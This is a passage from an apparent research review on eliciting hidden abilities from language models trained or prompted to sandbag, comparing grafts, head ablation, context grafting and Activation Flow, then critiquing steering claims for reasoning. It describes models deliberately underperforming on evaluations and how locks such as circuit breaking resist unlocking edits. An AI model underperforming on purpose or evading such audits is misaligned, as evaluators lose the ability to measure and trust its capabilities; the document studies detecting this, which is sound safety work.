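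| Model | Gap (points) | Recovered by graft | Recovered by removal | Accuracy lost when grafting with the password (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 | 99% | 92% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 | 92% | 51% | 4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 | 105% | 95% | −1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 39% | 19% | 22 |

Grafting recovered nearly all of the hidden ability in the three models specialised for code. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered much less and lowered the unlocked model's score by 22 points. In a single run with a fourth code model, StarCoder2-7B, it recovered 82% of the ability but lowered the unlocked model's score by 12 points.

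The results narrow the earlier finding on code but don't overturn it, because Le and colleagues built their own models and did not test the code models that Hofstätter and colleagues had used. Even removal, which doesn't use the honest value, recovered more than 90% of the gap in two of the new models, so their locks were evidently easy to undo. A better lock might withstand grafting.

### Switching off attention heads

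Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that change when it sandbags. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt for 400 MMLU questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt to underperform. They linked two heads if their outputs tended to vary together across questions. They kept the strongest quarter of the links and divided the heads into groups with many links among their members.

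Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their groups. This decrease appeared in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming groups, and even the smallest decrease was larger than any change from rewording the honest prompt. The researchers then selected the heads that had lost the most links and set their outputs to zero at only the last token of the prompt. This removes the outputs of whole heads instead of one direction.

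| Model and test | No edit | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3% | 22.4% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.8% | 22.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 14.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3% | 27.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.3% | 28.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.8% | 16.9% | 81.5% |

These controls are stricter than most in steering research. Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off three sets of random heads: some from the same layers as the selected heads, some with similar numbers of links, and some with outputs of similar size. None had nearly as large an effect as switching off the selected heads. Across the four models, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

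The size of the effect is less certain. Mistral-24B gained almost 29 points in the table, but only 12 to 18 points on the full MMLU test of 13,228 questions, depending on how the researchers measured links. When they combined the ablation with a prefill, Mistral scored only 36.8%. A prefill adds tokens after the prompt, so the model may no longer decide on its answer at the token where the heads are turned off.

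Prompting also matched or beat ablating heads in some models. In Qwen3-32B, a prefill scored 67.8% on MMLU and five solved examples scored 73.0%, both better than ablation. On the password-locked Mistral models, ablation scored 57.6% and 51.4%, about the same as a prefill. Ablation did clearly better than prompting in Mistral-24B, where a prefill scored 30.8% on MMLU, and in the circuit-broken instruction-tuned Mistral, where ablation scored 36.8% and the better of the two prompting methods scored 28.1%.

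Switching off more of the selected heads also moved the model's activations further along the difference-in-means direction from sandbagging to honest behaviour. This fits Le and colleagues' finding that such a direction controls the lock. But as Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge, this result doesn't show that the shift causes the recovery. Both could follow from some other effect of switching off the heads.

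### Steering towards "this is not a test"

If a model sandbags because it recognises a test, a vector that suppresses this recognition should stop the sandbagging. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* that a vector can suppress the recognition. They trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it recognised an evaluation. Adding a vector made the model write code during evaluation as it would in ordinary use. They computed the vector from the model as it was before this training, so an evaluator could prepare one in advance.

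But writing type hints is a habit, not an ability. Attempts to recover test scores with steering have given much weaker results. In an informal experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge. Steering with a direction that reliably distinguished test-like prompts from ordinary ones changed its accuracy by less than two points, no more than random directions did. The steering was weak enough to leave the model's text almost unchanged, so stronger steering might have worked.

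Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder has worked a little better, but it's hard to say why. Instructions to underperform lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 58.6% to 15.6% on similar questions. Features whose labels mentioned evaluation or misrepresentation recovered part of the loss, but so did a feature for Japanese emoticons. Perhaps any sufficiently strong disturbance weakens the effect of the instruction. Simply telling the model that it was in real use also helped.

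These methods may have done worse than grafts because of what they targeted. Le and colleagues computed their direction from the difference between hiding and not hiding the answer. A direction for recognising tests captures only a possible cause of hiding, and a model told to underperform will do so whether or not it recognises a test.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined sparse-autoencoder features in two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B but did no steering. Features related to errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active. However, the most active feature in the original, honest model was also related to refusal, so an auditor could easily have suspected the wrong model.

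Taylor and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both models' full performance on it. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. A gain after elicitation therefore shows that a model was scoring below its ability, but not that it did so deliberately.

### Recovered answers or recovered reasoning?

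Almost all of these tests are multiple choice, so a model could solve a problem normally and then switch to a wrong letter at the end. An edit that reversed the switch would restore the score without restoring any reasoning.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, found that a model can lose points simply by favoring one answer letter. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a smaller model, then scaled up the resulting weight change to push its score lower. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of the new wrong answers were D. At a milder setting, they estimated the average shift in the model's scores for the four answer letters and subtracted it on new questions. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, recovering about 55% of what the model had lost.

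A steering vector at the last layer can add a constant shift to the scores of the four letters, so it could recover half of a hidden ability just by cancelling a preference for D. But this can't explain Le and colleagues' strongest results, because many of their locked models scored close to zero. A model that always answers D would still score about 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

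It is a more plausible account of prompted sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study that instructed small models to underperform. If the models were avoiding answers they knew, we would expect them to score below chance, but none of the study's 12 tests found accuracy significantly below chance. Both models in the head-ablation table also started close to the chance level of 25% on MMLU, though their scores of 17% and 18% on ARC-Challenge suggest some real avoidance.

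The few tests with longer answers are less encouraging. Le and colleagues trained another version of their reinforcement-learning organism to write its answers freely, which spread the suppression over many tokens. In three of the four usable runs, they found no graft that both recovered the ability and kept the text fluent.

In a separate comparison, Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the selected heads in one of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked mathematics models, which then scored only 10.9%. In the original experiments, models of this kind solved close to half of the competition problems when given the password, and fine-tuning restored almost all of that performance. If the problems were similar, switching off the heads left most of the mathematical ability hidden.

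Researchers also built nearly all of these models to sandbag, which probably makes the ability easier to recover, because training a password lock involves showing the model many good answers alongside the password. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that learned a skill and the lock together needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned the skill first. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might adapt to elicitation attempts, which a trained lock cannot do.

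The closest result for long reasoning is still from Qwen3-8B, which was not sandbagging. A single vector recovered about 75% of the gap between its direct and thinking modes. A better test would train a reasoning model to write long, plausible but flawed solutions unless it saw a password. Such a model could not hide its ability by preferring one letter, and a graft would have to restore good decisions throughout the solution to recover its score.

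## Why does one edit unlock a hidden ability when another fails?

Reference grafts recovered nearly all of the hidden ability in password-locked models, including some where adding a vector had failed. Whether an edit works seems to depend mainly on how far it moves the activations and at which layer.

### A threshold between locked and unlocked

Le and colleagues measured where a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B lies along the difference-in-means direction. Without the password, its average coordinate is −28, and with the password it is +68. They then left out the password and set the coordinate to values in between. Accuracy stayed low for more than half of the distance, then jumped at about 61% of the way:

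threshold ≈ −28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ +31

The table compares several edits. The two additions are invented examples.

| Edit | Average coordinate afterwards | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28 | No |
| Add 30 | +2 | No |
| Remove (set to 0) | 0 | No |
| Add 60 | +32 | Barely |
| Set to the honest value | +68 | Yes |

Removal moves the model only 29% of the way from locked to unlocked. Across four training runs of this lock, removal recovered 34% of the gap on average, varying widely between runs, while grafting recovered 98%.

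The jump is steep but not instant, with most of the rise happening over about a third of the distance, roughly from +15 to +46. Some of that width could come from averaging over questions and training runs with slightly different thresholds.

Removing a direction works poorly because it sets the activation's coordinate along that direction to zero, which isn't a neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations are often far from zero, so a coordinate of zero doesn't mean that a behaviour is absent. When they removed the refusal direction from one recurrent model, it produced nonsense. The text stayed coherent when they set the coordinate relative to its average on harmless prompts.

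Removal can still work when zero is on the unlocked side of the threshold. It recovered 101% of the gap in Gemma-2-27B but only 6% in Qwen2.5-32B. Le and colleagues found that the size of the honest coordinate predicts these differences only weakly, so the position of the threshold probably varies between models too.

Like removal, a modest addition can leave the coordinate below the threshold. It also preserves differences between questions. If the locked coordinate is −40 on one question and −16 on another, adding 60 moves them to +20 and +44, and only the second passes the threshold. Setting the coordinate to +68 on both questions makes both pass.

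Le and colleagues use the threshold to explain why Hofstätter and colleagues could not unlock their models by adding vectors. But an addition of 96 would move the average to +68, so the threshold explains only why weak additions fail. Adding increasingly large vectors to the same locked models would test the explanation directly.

### Why the layer matters

Editing more layers does not necessarily help. In a password-locked Llama-3-8B, Le and colleagues recovered 100% of the gap by grafting at five selected layers and 74% by grafting at five random layers. Grafting at all the layers they considered, about the last two-thirds of the model, recovered only 45%.

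The same three researchers proposed an explanation in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They split the activation after each layer into two parts:

h = s·v + h⊥

Here v is the unit vector from locked to honest activations, s is the coordinate along it, and h⊥ is the rest of the activation, including information about the question. Early layers detect that the password is missing and set s to a sandbagging value. A later layer computes an answer from s and h⊥ and stores it in h⊥. After that, s no longer affects the answer.

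The researchers compare the model's computation to an exam paper with a sticky note in the margin. Early layers write "sandbag!" on the note, and a later layer reads it and writes an answer on the paper. An edit that erases the note changes the answer only if it comes after the last layer that writes on the note and before the layer that reads it.

A graft at a given layer acts after that layer has added its output and before the next layer reads the result. This gives three cases:

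| Position of the graft | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the last write | A later layer can write the sandbagging value again |
| From the last write to the first commit | The commit reads the honest value |
| After the first commit | The wrong answer is already in h⊥, which the graft leaves alone |

A single graft should therefore work when

last write ≤ edited layer ≤ first commit

where "first commit" means the layer whose output the committing step reads. If the last write comes after the first commit, no single layer satisfies the rule, and recovery may require grafts at several layers.

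One of the clearest examples is Qwen2.5-7B when instructed to answer wrongly. Single grafts worked from layer 14, where the largest write occurred, through layer 19, just before the estimated commit at layer 20.

Independent evidence suggests that models settle on an answer quite suddenly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the output step to the intermediate layers of four ordinary models. On 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and then hardly changed. After fine-tuning, the jump still occurred at the same layer. The method shows when the answer becomes readable as a letter, though the model may have worked it out earlier in another form.

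### Does the window rule predict success?

The researchers tested single-layer grafts on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each kind of lock five times per model, except the prompted one, which needs no training. They counted a run as a success if the graft closed at least 70% of the gap on school science questions.

| Type of lock | Successful runs | Median recovery in each model |
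|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 3 of 3 | 85–92% |
| Password-locked | 12 of 15 | 85–100% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 13 of 15 | 93–99% |
| Circuit-broken | 0 of 15 | 1–5% |

Excluding the circuit-broken models, 28 of 33 runs succeeded, with a median recovery of 96%. When the researchers reused the same directions and layers on a second science test, 25 runs succeeded and the median fell to 82%.

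To predict where a graft would work, they estimated the last write as the layer that changed s the most. Across the 33 runs, this estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with the best layer for grafting, and in the median run the best layer was one layer deeper than the estimate.

They estimated the first commit from how the activations cluster. If two questions lead to the same answer letter, their h⊥ should become more similar once the model has committed to that letter. They took the layer where this similarity increases most sharply as the first commit.

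However, the two estimates together do not predict which runs will succeed. In five runs, the estimated last write comes after the estimated first commit, so by the rule no single graft should work, but single grafts recovered 85% to 100% in all five. In the five runs that failed, a graft should have worked at at least one layer according to the estimates.

How the researchers trained the password locks may explain part of this. Without the password, the training answer was always the letter after the correct one, so a question whose answer is B was paired with C. Questions that share a wrong answer therefore share a right one, so clustering cannot distinguish the two.

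Three of the five unexpected successes were password-locked Mistral models. Their activations clustered at layer 16 or 19, but the largest writes came at layers 27 to 30, where grafts worked. These models may have computed the right answer by the middle layers and changed the answer letter in the late layers.

The researchers explain two of the failures in detail. In one Qwen model, writing continued until layer 26, past the estimated commit at layer 24. A single graft recovered 44% of the gap, while grafting at all the layers they considered recovered 95%, as expected under the rule. In one Mistral model, writing and committing seemed to happen gradually in the same layers, so no graft could come between them. Even grafting at all those layers recovered only 16% of the gap.

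### Circuit-broken models

Circuit breaking, the extra training that some password-locked models receive, turns this gradual pattern into a deliberate defence. On prompts without the password, it pushes middle-layer activations to be at right angles to their original values or to point away from them. It keeps the activations as they were when the prompt includes the password.

The lock then depends on more than one coordinate. Each middle layer changes the whole activation, so a graft that corrects one direction leaves thousands of others altered, and the next layer changes the activation again. In the 15 circuit-broken runs, single-layer grafts had a median recovery of 2%.

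Le and colleagues tried stronger edits on a circuit-broken Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fitted a map from the locked activations at each layer to the unlocked ones. The mapped activations came close to the unlocked values, especially along the original lock direction, but the map recovered no more than 2% of the performance gap. They conclude that later layers undo any fixed edit. The small remaining error could also explain the failure if it contains the information the model needs to pick the right answer.

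The circuit-broken model still has the ability. With the password, it scored within four points of the original, and removing the weights that circuit breaking added restored the ordinary password lock.

Circuit breaking does not resist every method in every model. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% in Le and colleagues' model, but both fine-tuning and a prefill worked well on Niyigaba and colleagues' circuit-broken Mistral base model.

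Multiple-choice scores can also hide the failure. Le and colleagues tested their graft on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released. The graft appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they compared only the scores of the answer letters. But much of the text was incoherent when the model wrote freely, and the recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent text.

### Replaying the password

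*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* introduces context grafting to unlock circuit-broken models. The method acts through attention. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token in each attention head. It compares the queries of later tokens with these keys to compute attention weights, then uses the weights to average the values. Software normally caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them.

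The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the start of a prompt containing the password, and the software saves the password's keys and values at every layer.
2. The model receives a new question without the password.
3. At every layer, the software inserts the saved keys and values where the password would have been.

This edit restored 100% of the hidden ability in all 30 password-locked and circuit-broken runs. The researchers also proved that it must work, apart from small rounding errors. Earlier tokens can influence the question tokens only through their keys and values. At the first layer, the question tokens have the same starting vectors and read the same keys and values as they would with the password in the prompt, so their vectors entering the second layer are also the same. The same argument applies at every later layer.

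Context grafting is provably equivalent to typing the password, so it would unlock any model that the password unlocks. The 100% recovery confirms that the ability survived circuit breaking, but the model's normal score with the password already showed that.

Calling this steering is also a stretch. The weights stay frozen and the model uses altered internal states, but the method replays one particular text that unlocks the ability instead of moving activations along a direction.

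A cache can be steered by adding averaged differences, as is usually done with activations. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) compared prompts whose examples included worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. They averaged the differences in keys and values and added the result once, at a single token position in every layer. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions rose by 0.9 to 5.0 points in six models, while GSM8K scores changed by −1.4 to +0.8 points. The same vectors apply to every question, so they cannot replay a specific prompt. Trying such averaged differences on circuit-broken models would be a fairer test of whether steering can unlock them.

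More surprisingly, a saved text with the wrong digits in the password worked as well as one with the real password, and so did an unrelated word and number in the same format. Leaving out the vertical bars around the real password reduced recovery to between 60% and 70%. Replaying a text is equivalent to typing it, so typing these wrong passwords should unlock the models too.

Wrong passwords probably work because of how the models were trained. The training compared prompts containing the password with prompts containing none, so the models never had to learn to reject a wrong one. An auditor could exploit this by trying many password-like strings, without access to the activations. But a model that sandbags strategically, rather than because it was trained to require a password, may not respond to one.

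### When there is no honest run to copy

An ordinary graft copies its target from honest runs, and Le and colleagues say the hard part is getting trustworthy ones from a real sandbagging model. They tried to estimate the direction from harmless science questions without using the password, then applied it to questions about hazardous knowledge. This recovered about 28% of the gap, while a direction taken from a few runs with the password recovered roughly 90% or more.

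Le and colleagues found in four models that directions worked within one type of sandbagging but transferred poorly to another. Within each type, their method recovered 96% to 104% of the gap. Directions from prompted sandbagging, which an auditor could easily get by comparing a prompt to answer wrongly with an honest prompt, recovered about 0% of the gap in password-locked models. Directions from password-locked models recovered a small and inconsistent share of the gap under prompting.

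The prompted and password-locked directions were nearly at right angles. Directions from reinforcement learning were a little closer to the password-locked ones, with cosine similarities of 0.17 to 0.26, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The directions also failed as detectors of another type of sandbagging. So an auditor who practises on a model told to sandbag may learn very little about unlocking one trained to do it.

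Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it needs good answers rather than honest runs. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning is less reliable but can often unlock a hidden ability without example answers, as long as someone can judge how good the model's attempts are.

Activation Flow, the method of Tan and colleagues, also needs only correct answers. It manufactures the activations that a graft would normally copy from an honest run:

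1. The locked model reads a set of questions with known answers. For each question, the method sets target scores for the four answer letters, with the correct letter 5 points above the highest wrong one.
2. It measures how the scores for all of the questions would respond to small changes in one shared vector, added at a single layer.
3. It changes the vector slightly to move the scores towards their targets, measures the responses again and repeats this 40 times.
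4. The activations with the vector added replace the honest ones in an ordinary graft. The method tries every layer and keeps the one that gets the most of the known questions right.

Reaching the targets exactly hurts accuracy on new questions. With 40 questions, a version that did so answered 92% of them correctly but only 61% of new ones. A version that changes the vector only along the five directions that affect the scores most answered 84% of the known questions and 85% of new ones correctly, so it seems to be unaffected by details specific to the examples.

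The table shows accuracy on new questions with 40 known answers. The honest graft copies real honest activations on the same 40 questions.

| Model and lock | Locked | Honest graft | Activation Flow | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, password | 0% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 14% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, password | 2% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
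| Mistral-7B, prompted | 6% | 75% | 69% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, password | 2% | 2% | 72% | 91% |

Average accuracy was already about 72% with ten known answers. Evaluators usually have the answer key to a multiple-choice test, so correct answers are much easier to get than honest runs. They would be harder to get for open-ended tasks that the evaluators cannot solve themselves.

The manufactured directions were nearly at right angles to the honest ones (median cosine similarity 0.05), even though both unlocked most of the models. This is possible because many different vectors can produce the same target scores. The known answers to forty questions with four letters each give only 160 target scores, while a vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers.

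Two steering directions at right angles can undo the same form of sandbagging, so the angle between the prompted and password-locked directions does not show that the two forms work differently. The directions' failure to transfer between the two forms is better evidence of a difference.

Activation Flow's results also weaken the causal model's explanation of its own failures. In the password-locked Mistral in the last row of the table, writing and committing seemed to happen in the same layers, supposedly leaving no place for a single graft. Activation Flow raised that model's accuracy to 72% with a graft at one layer. It also reached 82% on a password-locked Qwen model where the honest graft failed at every layer. In both cases a single-layer edit could work, but the honest direction was the wrong one to use.

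Activation Flow may also work through a different path in the model. In the eight locked models where single honest grafts had worked at some layers, it selected one of those layers in only 103 of 240 trials, while the honest graft did so in 224. Tan and colleagues did not test Activation Flow on circuit-broken models. That test would show whether those models resist all single-layer edits or only edits along the directions researchers have tried.

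## When does steering fail to improve reasoning, or only appear to?

An ordinary model may have no hidden ability for a vector to recover, unlike a model made to hide one. Two direct attempts to improve reasoning by steering, both from October 2026, produced little or no gain. Some earlier successes also look weaker once we account for how the researchers measured them.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

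An obvious vector to try is one that points from incorrect reasoning to correct reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) searched for one in a model small enough to test hundreds of settings.

Their task, ChainSearch, comes from the numbers round of the TV show *Countdown*. The model receives six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and must reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once. It writes out every step, and it can write BACK to return to an earlier state. This smaller puzzle has three numbers and a target of 150.

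| Step | Numbers left | Can the model still reach 150? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 25, 50 | Yes |
| 25 + 50 = 75 | 4, 75 | No |
| BACK | 4, 25, 50 | Yes |
| 4 × 25 = 100 | 50, 100 | Yes |
| 50 + 100 = 150 | 150 | Reached |

In most mathematics problems, it is hard to tell whether a half-finished solution is still on track, but in ChainSearch a program can check every step. Checking by eye is less reliable. For example, the paper describes 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for a target of 425, but 450 − 50/(3 − 10/10) = 425. This error probably doesn't affect the results, because the study used 6.9 million labelled positions, too many to label by hand.

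Nwadike and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters from scratch on these puzzles, and it solved 71% of new ones. More than 99% of its final answers were readable, so a vector could add almost nothing to its accuracy by improving their format.

They then looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect reasoning. Under one definition, reasoning was correct if the current state could still reach the target, and under the other, if the final answer was right. They tried difference-in-means vectors, trained vectors, and linear probes (simple classifiers whose weights also define a direction) at many token positions and at up to 41 places inside the model.

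The directions predicted correctness well. By the end of the trace, a probe ranked a trace with a right answer above one with a wrong answer about 94% of the time, and it did better than chance even near the start.

Steering with the same directions hardly changed the number of puzzles solved. The table shows three of the tests on attention heads, each with 256 puzzles. No other setting in that comparison fixed more than five puzzles.

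| Vector | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5 | 4 | +0.4 points |
| Trained vector | 5 | 3 | +0.8 points |
| Linear probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 points |

Nwadike and colleagues also varied the strength, sign and token position of the steering, and the part of the model they edited, but none of these changes reliably helped. Steering at more points in each trace changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

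The tests could have missed a small benefit. A vector that fixed eight puzzles and broke none, a gain of three points, would have been noticeable, but a one-point gain would not. The comparison of strengths also used only 16 validation puzzles per setting, and the model would normally fail about five of them, so the chosen strengths may not have been the best.

### Why a predictor of success need not cause success

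A correctness direction may predict whether the model will succeed without improving its reasoning when added. Moving the needle on a car's fuel gauge doesn't add fuel, either. In the small puzzle, the model goes wrong by adding 25 and 50. Adding a vector for "on track" after that step still leaves it with 4 and 75, which can't make 150. The vector might even do harm by keeping the model from backtracking, if later layers use the signal to decide when to write BACK.

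The direction can also reflect how hard a puzzle is. The model solves easy puzzles more often, so an activation that encodes how easy the target is to reach will predict success from the start. Steering the model along this direction on a hard puzzle changes the difficulty signal that later layers receive without making the puzzle easier.

The trained vectors didn't avoid this problem, even though Nwadike and colleagues fitted them to make correct final answers more probable. They fitted the vectors on traces that the model had already written, but at test time the model also had to write a new search. If the search in a training trace had failed, the target was a correct expression from a separate solver, and a fixed vector can't contain a different expression for every puzzle.

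These vectors may have had no latent capability to elicit. The ChainSearch model learned one procedure for one task and always uses it, whereas Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode to switch on. The result is therefore strong evidence that predicting correctness is not enough for steering, but weaker evidence about large models that can tackle a problem in several ways.

A signal that predicts failure can still help decide when to steer. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) describes a method that corrected some wrong answers but turned some right ones wrong. The researchers trained a classifier on activations from the prompt to predict whether the model would fail, then steered only when it predicted failure. On AIME problems, the classifier rated a random failure as more likely to fail than a random success 83% of the time.

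### Copying a stronger model's solutions

A steering vector might help more if it were derived from the solutions of a model that is better at math. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RealControlBench*, as part of a wider benchmark of steering methods. They paired correct GPT-5.1 solutions to 160 MATH-500 problems with the steered model's own attempts, then derived steering vectors from the difference in activations between the two.

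They used 60 other problems to choose the layer and strength, and tested on the remaining 280. They then applied the same settings to two harder contests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 40 AMC problems and 30 AIME problems. The instruction in the second row asks for the desired behaviour in words.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: MATH | AMC | AIME | Llama 3.1 8B: MATH | AMC | AIME |
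|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81.4% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Instruction | 79.3% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 52.1% | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| Difference in means | 83.9% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Main axis of the activations | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.3% | 48.9% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Main axis of the paired differences | 82.9% | 60.0% | 26.7% | 49.6% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe | 84.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% | 51.8% | 27.5% | 3.3% |
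| Selected attention heads | 83.2% | 57.5% | 23.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

On the MATH problems, the best steering method gained 2.9 points in Qwen, 3.2 in Llama and 0.7 in Gemma 2 9B. Averaging over all the methods, instead of picking the best one after seeing the results, reduces these gains to 2.2, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

GPT-5.1's solutions in the pairs were all correct. If we therefore take its accuracy to be 100%, even the best vectors closed only about 15% of the accuracy gap between Qwen and GPT-5.1, 6% for Llama and 1% for Gemma, so they mostly failed to transfer the stronger model's competence.

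That is unsurprising given how Cai and colleagues built the vectors. Qwen solves about 81% of these problems by itself, so only about 30 of its 160 attempts would have been wrong. Most pairs compared two correct solutions, and the consistent difference between them was probably GPT-5.1's style.

Llama is a better test because about half of its attempts would have been wrong, and it gained almost nothing on average.

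Qwen's AIME score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, but that is only five more problems solved, eight instead of three, and the baseline seems low. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measured 24% for the same model and contest in direct mode, without steering. Every method in the table is compared with the same baseline run, so if Qwen was unlucky or ran out of tokens in that run, the gains are overstated for all of them.

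### Two early claims

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, were among the first to report that a vector could improve reasoning. They tested three tasks:

| Task | Example | Models | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | "John gave the groceries to" (Mary) | Pythia, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters | 2,000 per sentence type, a fifth for testing |
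| Simple deduction | Mice fear wolves and Gertrude is a mouse, so what does she fear? | Mistral 7B Instruct | 2,000, a fifth for testing |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white | Mistral 7B Instruct | 400 to build the vector |

Each baseline was the same model without the vector. Højer and colleagues plot accuracy against steering strength instead of reporting a single gain with a margin of error, and they describe the gains in the Pythia models as slight. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose at some negative strengths, and they call the curve jagged. In one example, the unsteered model added 2 and ½ to get 2.5 bolts, while the steered model correctly answered 3.

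A negative strength does not necessarily steer the model away from reasoning, because they computed these vectors as the main axis of variation between good and bad examples, and the sign of such an axis is arbitrary. The bigger concern is that they tried strengths from −3 to 3 and describe no separate set of problems for choosing among them.

A vector from the deduction task raised mathematics accuracy almost as much as one from the mathematics problems. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture something common to reasoning. However, one of their two methods for building vectors used strings of 75 random characters as the examples of bad reasoning. A vector built that way would mainly separate ordinary text from gibberish, and would be similar for any task. Their results show that editing one middle layer can change a model's working and sometimes correct it, but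 not that the model has a general direction for reasoning.

An informal experiment from the same year led to the bolder claim that steering at run time can beat post-training. The experimenter steered Llama 3.2 1B along the difference between its activations on reasoning tasks and on memory tasks. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the steered model beat the instruction-tuned version and came close to the 23% scored by a model trained for reasoning.

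Neither comparison is demanding. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing scores roughly 10%, and 23% is far below what full-sized reasoning models score. Instruction tuning, which mainly teaches a model to follow requests, had added only about three points. The result also comes from the best of the model's 16 layers, and the experimenter acknowledges having no random-direction control. The result justifies a better experiment, but it doesn't show that steering can replace post-training.

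### Gains from readable answers and lucky settings

Better formatting alone can produce a large gain in measured accuracy. Suppose a model solves 60% of a test but puts its answer in the required box only 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. It scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. A vector that raises the share of boxed answers to 95% raises the score to 57%, even though the model solves no more problems than before. Researchers can check for this by reporting the share of readable answers alongside accuracy, as Nwadike and colleagues did. A single opening word or a baseline that samples its tokens can similarly distort a gain.

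Lettered answers can also make steering appear to work. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same size. With the answer labels in their original order, the steering vectors had a large effect beyond that of the random ones, averaging 4.9 on a standardised scale, but the average fell to zero when the labels were reversed. The vectors seem to have acted partly on the labels, which the comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed.

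Choosing the layer or strength on the test set can make steering appear to improve reasoning when it doesn't. Suppose 20 useless settings each change the result on 10 of 100 problems, and each change is equally likely to fix an answer or break one. The net change for one setting has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2 problems. If the settings are independent, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, an apparent gain of about six points. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar results, which reduces the inflation in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

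The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of problems and report the score on another. The control's setting should be chosen the same way. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) took vectors from text-only models and added them to models that also process images. Averaged over six tests, one Qwen model scored 66.6% without steering, 68.3% with the vectors and 66.4% with random vectors of the same size.

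This is good evidence that size alone does not explain the gain. But the researchers tested the random vectors at the layers and strength selected for the real ones. If they selected those settings for their accuracy, the selection could have inflated the real vectors' score by chance, but not the random vectors' score. A stricter control would also search for the best settings for each random vector.

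### Three points on thirty problems

Many of the results on hard mathematics come from AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 9.1 points

when p is 0.5. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, 12.9 points, and a 95% margin of about 1.96 times that. A measured gain of 3 points is therefore 3 ± 25 points. With one attempt per problem, a 3-point gain isn't even possible, because a single problem is worth 3.3.

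Using the same problems with and without steering makes the comparison more precise, because only the problems whose result changes add noise. If steering fixes b answers and breaks c, then

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

Suppose a vector fixes four answers and breaks three on a 30-question test. The gain is 3.3 points, with a standard error of √7/30 ≈ 8.8 points. The 95% margin of error is about 17 points, far too wide to show whether the vector helps or hurts.

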